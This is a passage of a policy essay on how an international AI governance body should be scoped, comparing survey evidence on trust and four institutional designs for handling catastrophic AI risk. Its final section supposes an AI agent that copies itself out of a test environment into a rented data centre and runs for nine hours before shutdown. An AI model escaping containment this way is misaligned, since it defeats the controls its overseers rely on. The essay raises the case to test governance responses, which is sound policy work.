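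In *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, four students in Geneva (Ebner, Jamal and colleagues) reach a similar conclusion from interviews and a survey. The experts they consulted ranked military uses of AI as the most severe risk, followed by harms to society as a whole, and seldom discussed catastrophe separately from weak government. But the students had defined catastrophic risk to include disinformation and economic disruption, which partly explains the result. Their main case, Latin America, still raises a practical problem for a narrow body, because a warning about a dangerous model would be of little use to a government with nobody to act on it. The region has no shared framework for AI, little money for regulators and a heavy dependence on foreign companies.

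The fourth step would imply that the Universal Postal Union lacks legitimacy in countries with malaria, because it does nothing about the disease. Yet those countries still follow its rules on international mail. A specialised body can be legitimate without dealing with what matters most to each member. Critics can reply that the World Health Organization deals with malaria, whereas AI's everyday harms might have no comparable body. The objection then concerns the whole set of institutions, and whether the richest states equip only the one that deals with their own fears.

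### What supporters of a narrow body reply

Supporters of a narrow mandate often point out that a global catastrophe would also strike states that have no AI laboratories. A virus designed with an American AI model could kill people in Bolivia, which might be among the last countries to get a vaccine. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a Covid-19 vaccine.

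Poorer states have good reason to care about catastrophic risk, but they could still rank it below other needs. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a million people in one country, and its yearly probability is 0.1%. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. If AI tools for rural clinics would save 3,000 people a year, the government has reason to put access to those tools first. At a probability of 0.5%, the expected toll is 5,000, and the government has reason to put prevention first. Nobody knows the true probability, so governments can reasonably disagree. The more a catastrophe would hurt a poorer state such as Bolivia, the stronger that state's claim to a say in how the body prevents one.

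Another reply is that other organisations already deal with labour, rights and development. The International Labour Organization sets labour standards. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021 and has a method for assessing whether a country is ready to follow it. That same year, the UN's human rights office recommended that governments ban AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law. Hickok and colleagues note that in July 2026 Guterres announced a global fund for AI and a network for building countries' capacity.

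Existing organisations would therefore still cover these subjects if the new body had a narrow mandate. But UNESCO's recommendation is not binding, and the United States, home to most frontier developers, is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. If the catastrophe body could send inspectors into a company while the human rights office could only publish advice, critics would see that governments took catastrophic risks more seriously than human rights. Supporters of a narrow mandate could answer these critics better by strengthening the existing organisations than by pointing out that they exist.

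Supporters of narrow mandates also argue that a body that claims less authority needs less justification. The principle is sound, but a catastrophe-only body that could halt a model would need much more justification than the UN's panel, which covers far more issues but only advises. The catastrophe body's orders would also have effects outside its mandate, as in the Malawian clinics. To decide fairly, it would have to hear from people who would lose a useful tool, even though its mandate does not cover access to AI.

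Supporters can find a more promising argument in Buchanan and Keohane, who would judge an institution partly by whether a feasible alternative could do significantly better. If governments would agree to a narrow body but not to a broad one with the same powers, the narrow body's neglect of other harms would count less against it. That neglect would be much harder to defend if a broad body were equally feasible and just as good at preventing disasters.

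### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

Some critics think that focusing on catastrophe does harm even before an international body exists, because it distracts from present harms. In 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line and disputes it.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out three conditions for the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. A supposed effect, such as more investment in AI, has to be real, talk of existential risk has to have caused it, and it has to take something away from work on present harms. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment. The paper still accepts that talk of catastrophe could distract people if it is very abstract, concerns only future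 systems and plays down current harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individuals. They recruited 10,800 people through the online platform Prolific for three experiments: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI's existential risks, a second read about its immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

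Participants then rated AI's capability to cause existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The researchers worried that "capability" mixed two ideas, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they used all three measures. The table shows how the existential headlines changed ratings compared with the control group. The P-value, corrected for the many hypotheses tested, is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect.

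| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
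| Impact of immediate risks | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risks. Only the fall in perceived impact in May fits the distraction claim. That fall narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The June figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the change in perceived impact, so a large fall in that setting is unlikely. The June participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

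These results count against a simple version of the claim, but only for Americans and Britons who had just read five headlines. Years of news coverage could affect people differently, and nobody ran the same test in Kenya or Brazil. Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

The bigger gap is between attitudes and institutions, because a participant can rate both risks higher, while a minister with 30 new posts has to divide them between the two. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas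 can make documented harms less visible.

It is hard to tell from actual decisions whether fear of extinction crowds out concern about other harms. British ministers dropped bias from their AI institute's work, which looks like crowding out, but their reasons may have had more to do with national security than with fear of extinction. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, when talk of extinction was common, and included rules on discrimination as well as on the most capable models, but nobody can say how much stronger those on discrimination would have been without that talk.

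### What surveys say about trust

Surveys measure legitimacy only in the sociological sense. Political scientists have run such surveys on older organisations for decades, usually asking people how much confidence they have in them. *Legitimacy and Communication in Global Governance* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2023) found that citizens' views differ by country, organisation and year, with no steady decline.

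Leaders tend to trust international organisations more than citizens do. *Elite attitudes toward global governance*, by Scholte, Tallberg and Verhaegen, reports on a survey of people in leading positions in government, politics, business, the media, research and civil society. Their research programme compared 599 of these leaders in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States with citizens of those countries, who had answered a similar question in the World Values Survey. Both groups rated their confidence in six organisations, including the UN and the World Health Organization, from 0 (none at all) to 3 (a great deal). Leaders averaged 1.8 and citizens 1.4. The gap was widest for the UN, at 0.6. Among the leaders, civil servants differed most from citizens, so officials who design an AI body could overestimate how much the public will trust it.

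People may also judge a body by things that have little to do with its scope. Dellmuth and Tallberg's *The social legitimacy of international organisations* (2014) tested three explanations of people's confidence in the UN: that it represents their interests, that it performs well, and that they trust institutions at home. It found support for the second and third, but little for the first. If the same is true of AI, a Brazilian's trust in her own country's institutions may affect her view of an AI body more than whether the body covers jobs. However, *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019), which used a survey experiment in four countries, found that both procedure and performance affected people's views. Fewer of an organisation's qualities affected those views in security than in economic governance. That might help a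 catastrophe-only body, if people saw it as dealing with security.

Support for international cooperation in general is fairly strong. In the Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025), a poll of 36,405 adults in 34 countries, most people wanted nations to work together on common threats even if that meant compromising some national interests. Devex's *Public backs global cooperation as trust in institutions falters* reports that about 58% trusted the UN. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* collects ten questions about international AI governance from ten countries and reports 61.6% agreement.

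More detailed evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg's survey of seven countries in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a Pew Research Center survey on trust in three powers (2025). There are also two American surveys, a Fox News poll from May 2026 and a RAND study by Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*.

| Survey | People | What they had to judge | Result |
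|---|---|---|---|
| Lundgren and Tallberg | 14,239 adults in seven countries | Which of two proposals for regulating AI they preferred | "International level" beat "national level" by about 3 points |
| Pew Research Center | Adults in 25 countries | Whether they trusted the EU, the US and China to regulate AI effectively | Medians of 53%, 37% and 27% |
| Fox News | 1,002 registered US voters | Whether to coordinate with other countries on AI or act independently | Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, six in ten Republicans independence |
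| Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 US adults | Whether powerful AI needs oversight, and what kinds of institution they would trust with it | Very strong support for oversight |

The Pew answers show how much people's trust in a regulator depends on who the regulator is. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States to regulate AI, but only 15% of those on the left did. An international body that people saw as American or Chinese might also struggle to win trust, whether its mandate was narrow or broad.

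Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment is most informative about developing countries. In December 2025, they showed each respondent nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in purpose ("people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI"), in whether governments or companies would write the rules, and in whether the rules would be national or international. Support for international rules was higher than for national ones by 7 percentage points in South Africa, 5.4 in India and 4.6 in Brazil, compared with 4.2 in Germany and 3.4 in Britain. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules by 4 points. So the public in South Africa, India and Brazil did not seem hostile to international authority over AI, though Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask about any particular body.

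The preference for international rules was also stronger for warfare (5 points) than for the workplace or policing (about 2 each), which gives a little support to a body limited to mass-casualty risks. But people preferred safety to innovation by a similar margin in all three areas (14 points for warfare and 12 for each of the others). The question introductions mentioned lost jobs in the workplace and bias and privacy in policing, so people who chose "safety" in those two areas were probably thinking of harms that a narrow body would leave out.

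Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask how many issues an international body should cover, and none of the other AI surveys appears to include the question. Researchers could easily test this with the same method by adding the body's scope as a fourth feature of each proposal. Some proposed bodies would deal only with AI disasters, and others would also deal with bias, jobs and access. Researchers could then tell half the participants that other UN agencies already work on the additional issues and see whether support for the narrow body rises.

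## Designs that join a narrow task to broad support

Founders could combine a narrow mandate with a broad one by giving work on catastrophic risk its own place inside or beside an institution that most states support. The four main ways to do this are two separate reports, a summit with two tracks, a treaty that states extend in stages, and a protected unit in a larger agency. They differ mainly in what the specialists have to share with everyone else, such as a budget, a governing council or a publication date.

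### Two reports from two bodies

Pouget and colleagues based their plan on a workshop that Oxford University's AI governance initiative and the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, held in July 2024. They argued that no single process could assess AI quickly, rigorously and in a way that most governments would accept. A report on advanced AI alone would frustrate countries that care more about sharing in AI's benefits, while a broad report would take longer and give governments more to argue about.

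They therefore wanted the UN to write a broad report together with its member states, following the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). IPCC scientists write the long reports, and representatives of 195 governments approve the summaries line by line. A cycle usually takes five to seven years, but negotiating the summaries commits governments to the findings. It can also weaken the findings, and critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise.

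A different organisation would publish a report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year. Independent academics from several countries would control the text, and governments would do little more than endorse the list of questions. The academics could then make forecasts and describe possible futures, which governments might otherwise fight over. Like the first scientific report, this one would cover only advanced AI, but it would include risks that are not catastrophic.

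Pouget and colleagues advised against letting the UN run both reports. They thought it would probably work too slowly for a field that changes within months. Its staff would have many other AI issues to cover, and it lacked specialists like those the British institute had provided for the first scientific report. Governments might also press the independent authors to align their findings with the negotiated report. If the world could manage only one process, however, Pouget and colleagues thought a UN-led one would be the most viable.

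They found no ideal host for the independent report. The network of national safety institutes had technical skill but few members, most of them rich countries. The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, had long experience with yearly expert reports but was unlikely to admit China as an equal. The International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, had a wider reach but often got its funding project by project. The independent report would therefore face the same funding and legitimacy problems as other narrow bodies. A formal agreement with the UN or shared advisers could help, but a shared publication date would let delays in one report hold up the other.

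Governments followed only part of this advice. Scientists write the UN panel's reports, and governments have no right to approve the text, although the UN General Assembly can question the co-chairs up to twice a year. Pouget and colleagues had warned against a scientist-led process at the UN, fearing it would dilute the discussion of AI risks and lose the political support that comes from writing a report with governments.

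Some evidence supports both fears. The panel's first report gave mass-casualty risk little space, and the United States voted against appointing the members. According to Inquirer, an American representative said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection was not transparent. Guterres said three UN bodies had independently reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. But writing the report jointly with governments might not have satisfied the United States either. Joint writing would also have made it much harder for the panel to publish its brief on loss of control about two months after the Hugging Face incident.

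The independent report has also continued, so the world has one broad report and one on advanced AI. The independent report still appears to lack a permanent international host. Yoshua Bengio chairs it and also co-chairs the UN panel. Pouget and colleagues recommended sharing experts this way. It makes coordination easier, but it also makes the two reports less useful as checks on each other, because the same mistaken judgement could end up in both.

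### Two tracks at the AI summits

Velasco and colleagues wrote their memo before the Paris summit of February 2025, though it went onto an online research archive in January 2026. They compared three possible scopes for the summit series:

- the safety of advanced AI, as at Bletchley;
- the risks and benefits of advanced AI, as at Seoul;
- advanced AI together with general AI issues such as work and culture, as France was planning for Paris.

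They worried that the widest scope would bring in many more technology companies and draw the summits into other disputes, such as how to regulate social media. But they thought a summit about safety alone might seem too negative. So they recommended a core track on governing advanced AI, called Track 1, and a wider Track 2 on using AI in the public interest. Governments would keep their political declarations mainly for Track 1.

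Track 1 might include 15 countries and the European Union, selected by criteria such as their AI capabilities, experts and authority over leading developers. The main AI companies would take part too, perhaps as observers. Track 1 governments would set their own agenda several years ahead and choose each host from among themselves two years in advance. The host would set the agenda for Track 2. A small permanent team would keep records, and there would be meetings between summits to check progress on earlier promises.

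This arrangement might have kept the thresholds for severe risks, which ministers promised at Seoul, on the agenda in Paris. France could have added culture and jobs to Track 2 without displacing the thresholds. But the memo's plan would still give hosts "final authority over their summit's deliverables", so a host could let Track 1 discuss the thresholds and then leave them out of the results.

Its membership would also invite criticism. The suggested list for Track 1 has no African or Latin American country, though Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda attended Bletchley. They could join Track 2 only if the host or a committee of Track 1 members proposed them. Velasco and colleagues argue that a small group reaches decisions more easily, and that countries with fewer resources already take part in institutions that deal with broader AI issues. That argument is reasonable for education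 or farming but not for loss of control, because an escaped agent could damage a hospital in Nairobi as easily as one in Madrid. It would also look bad if OpenAI had a seat and Kenya did not. A few rotating seats for other regions would help without making the group much larger.

Even a small Track 1 would need the United States and China to agree, and having fewer participants does not make that easier. Another objection is that a separate track for advanced AI could divide the field artificially. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge this but think the special risks of these systems justify a separate track.

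### A framework convention with protocols

A framework convention is a treaty that states build in two steps. States first agree on aims, general duties and a permanent forum for further talks (Villalobos and Maas 2024, *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*). They then add specific duties in separate agreements called protocols, which usually only members of the original treaty can join.

A protocol can follow a general convention quickly or slowly. States agreed in 1985 on a general convention to protect the ozone layer and added the Montreal Protocol two years later. They signed the climate convention in 1992 but did not adopt the Kyoto Protocol, with its binding emissions targets, until 1997. The Kyoto Protocol took effect in 2005, and the United States never ratified it.

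In 2024, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework treaty for AI in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*. Its three broad aims would be to share AI's benefits, reduce global risks, and make legitimate decisions about the technology's future. They list nine possible protocols, on subjects such as access to AI tools, concentrated power and military AI.

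They would give early priority to a protocol on public safety, which would cover the use of AI as a weapon and loss of control. Their reasons are that such disasters could kill millions of people or more, could become possible within a few years, and are something all societies want to avoid. Governments could negotiate other protocols at the same time. The safety protocol would have a nearly narrow mandate, and would sort AI systems into four tiers:

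| Risk to global public safety | Who could develop the system |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Anyone, subject to national law |
| Manageable | Licensed developers that meet common international standards |
| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory |
| Unacceptable | Nobody, until safeguards improve |

A council of governments would set the thresholds between tiers, a scientific commission would assess the risks, and an agency would write standards and check compliance. The protocol could also create the joint laboratory and a body to settle disputes. When scientists disagreed, governments would use the most cautious reasonable estimate.

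Suppose scientists estimate the yearly chance that a new AI system causes a catastrophe at between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 5,000. Suppose also that the limit for licensed developers is 1 in 10,000, the figure regulators typically use for severe damage to a nuclear reactor's core. The most cautious estimate, 1 in 5,000, exceeds the limit, so only the joint laboratory could develop the system.

Wider issues could still enter the protocol, because Cass-Beggs and colleagues say governments should accept global risks only where global benefits justify them. If a risky system might also discover a cheap malaria drug, the council would have to weigh the lives the drug could save against the risk of disaster. African members would then have good reason to raise development issues in a body meant to deal only with safety.

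A bigger danger is that states sign the convention but never agree on strong protocols. Villalobos and Maas note that many framework conventions have been ineffective, and recommend a hybrid in which the original treaty contains firm duties where states agree. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste, for instance, set detailed rules for moving waste between countries but left liability for a later protocol. An AI convention could require states to report serious incidents from the start and leave the joint laboratory for later.

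The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study by a Berlin think tank, found that the European Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations. Each country can decide how to apply the convention to private companies, which build nearly all frontier models. Villalobos and Maas add that the convention makes exceptions for national security and for work done before a system's release, and that it contains less on the risks of more advanced models. An AI system's escape during testing could therefore fall outside the convention.

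Separate protocols can also undo the bargain that makes a broad agreement attractive. If states can choose which protocols to sign, poorer states might sign only the one on access to AI, and states with leading developers only the one on safety. The founders could prevent this by offering help with access only to states that accept the safety protocol. But they would then have to settle both subjects together, losing some of the speed that Cass-Beggs and colleagues want. Governments may soon have to consider this problem, since Singapore has proposed a convention of this type at the UN.

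### A protected unit inside a broad agency

Ring-fencing would put a unit for catastrophic risk inside an agency that also deals with jobs, bias and development. The unit would have its own head, budget line and right to publish. The agency's director could not simply move the unit's testers to easier work to get more visible results. Accascina's proposed UN unit for evaluating models could take this form.

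WHO has tried two versions of the design. It created the weaker one after critics attacked its slow response to the 2014 Ebola epidemic. An advisory group recommended a single programme for outbreaks and other emergencies, with one line of accountability and one financing system, according to IP-Watch's *WHO Must Reform Emergency Response, Adopt Unified Mechanism, Advisory Group Says* (2016). WHO set up the programme that year, along with an independent oversight committee. By 2017, the committee thought WHO had made progress towards clear lines of authority, according to Devex's *18 months in, how is WHO's health emergencies program working*.

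The financial protection worked less well. Devex's *Enough for Ebola but not for pandemics* reports that, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the committee found the programme's response team overstretched and its budget "too modest" for such an emergency. WHO also had a contingency fund to pay for the start of an emergency response, but the fund was chronically short of money, and WHO had at times used it for other purposes. Covid-19 would have strained almost any budget, but ring-fencing should prevent an emergency fund from being spent on other things.

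The oversight committee at first reported to WHO's executive board and its assembly of member states. Since 2018, according to WHO, it has reported to the assembly through the Director-General, who runs the organisation the committee is meant to oversee. A WHO document records that the committee later widened its work to cover what other departments contribute to emergency work, and that it said it would keep its independence. Wider oversight made sense because a response to an outbreak depends on many people outside the emergencies programme. In *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies*, Ramakrishnan (2026) of the advocacy group Third World Network argued that WHO's emergency work was still fragmented ten years after the reform.

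The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) has much stronger protection. WHO's members created it in 1965 as an extension of WHO, but it has its own governing council, made up of its participating states and WHO's Director-General. That council elects the agency's director, and a separate scientific council reviews the research, according to IARC's *Governance*. WHO's Director-General therefore cannot choose IARC's director alone.

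IARC has kept its right to publish through serious disputes. In 2015, it classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. A year later, an expert meeting organised by WHO and the UN's food agency concluded that traces in food were unlikely to cause cancer in people. Both findings can be true, because IARC assesses whether a substance can cause cancer, while the meeting assessed how likely glyphosate was to do so at the levels people eat. But many people saw a contradiction, and the manufacturer and some American legislators attacked IARC. IARC's *Minutes of the Third Meeting* (2018) show that coordination with WHO was on its governing council's agenda that May. IARC still published its own verdict on the sweetener aspartame in 2023, on the same day as another expert group's advice on safe amounts.

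A ring-fenced AI unit could face the same difficulty. It might report that a model can help someone make a pathogen, while the rest of the agency tells hospitals that the model is safe for ordinary use. The unit and the rest of the agency would need to explain the difference together, without letting the agency's director block the unit's report.

Separate governance has not made IARC financially secure. In May 2025, its council discussed sustainable financing and repayments to its reserve fund, according to IARC's *Minutes of the Second Meeting* (2025). At the next session, a working group called for more predictable funding that would protect scientific independence, according to IARC's minutes. It also proposed a standing budget committee, because the council had too little time to examine the accounts. So a unit with its own council can decide how to spend its money, but it still has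 to persuade states to provide enough.

### How the designs compare

The table assumes that founders carry out each design roughly as its supporters intend.

| | Two reports | Two-track summit | Framework convention | Ring-fenced unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Focus** | Strong in the report on advanced AI | Strong if Track 1 controls its results as well as its agenda | Strong once a safety protocol exists | Strong while the unit controls its staff and money |
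| **Capture** | Governments have little control over the independent report, but companies hold much of the data | Companies take part, and a few states choose the other participants | States can weaken each protocol while negotiating it | The agency's director and donors can put pressure on the unit |
| **Support** | Easy to obtain, because reports bind nobody | Needs few states, but they include the United States and China | Offers something to most states, though few may accept the strictest duties | States may join for the agency's other work |
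| **Funding** | The independent report needs a host and its own donors | Hosts pay for most of it | Each protocol may need its own budget | Shared dues help, if the agency can't divert them |
| **Legitimacy** | The UN report can reach every government, while the other relies on its scientists' reputation | Weak among states outside Track 1 | Potentially the highest, if most states help write the rules | High if the agency's members freely chose to protect the unit |

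These designs would also have very different powers. Reports can provide warnings and a summit can produce promises, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues' safety protocol could forbid a company to build a model. This may be why the two reports already exist and the protocol does not. A ring-fenced unit could have weak or strong powers, depending on what states gave its parent agency.

Founders can also combine the designs. The independent report could supply evidence for a safety protocol, and the protocol's agency could be a ring-fenced unit in an existing organisation. Housing the agency there might save money, but it would also give the parent organisation a way to interfere.

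### A near loss of control during a quarrel over aid

Suppose a developer reports that an AI agent copied itself from a test environment to a rented data centre in Brazil, where it ran for nine hours before engineers shut it down. Several other developers use the same containment software, so their agents might be able to escape the same way. Meanwhile, poorer states are demanding a $2 billion fund for computing power and training. Rich states have offered $300 million, and the poorer states refuse to approve anything else until the offer improves.

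If the UN wrote its broad report jointly with governments, as Pouget and colleagues wanted, the quarrel could stop the report completely. The independent report could still carry a warning within weeks, but its purpose would be to summarise existing research, and it would come with no right to the developer's records. Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries could remove trade secrets before passing on such data. Even then, nobody would be responsible for checking whether other developers had fixed the flaw.

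With a two-track summit, Track 1 could call an extra meeting where the developers could explain the flaw to one another directly. Most of the states demanding aid would be in Track 2, so they could not block the meeting. But India is on the suggested list for Track 1 and might hold up a joint statement to get a larger fund. Brazil, where the agent was running, is not on the list and might have to ask for an invitation.

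Under a framework convention, the response would depend largely on whether the safety protocol was already in force. If it was, the agency could examine the developer's records and inspect the other companies, and the commission could recommend moving similar agents to a stricter tier. The quarrel would not interfere as long as the protocol had its own budget and voting rules. If states were still negotiating the protocol, they would have only general duties to cooperate. The escape might frighten them into finishing it, or the poorer states might demand the $2 billion in return for signing.

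A ring-fenced unit could send testers the same day if it had the authority and the money. If the inquiry cost $6 million and the unit had a $10 million reserve that only its head could spend, it would not need to ask the quarrelling members for money. But if the agency's director could also draw on the reserve and had already spent $7 million of it on another programme, the unit could pay for only half the inquiry. The unit would also need the right to publish its findings, because a director who wanted to keep the aid talks calm might hold them back. Other developers would then keep using the faulty containment software until the talks ended.
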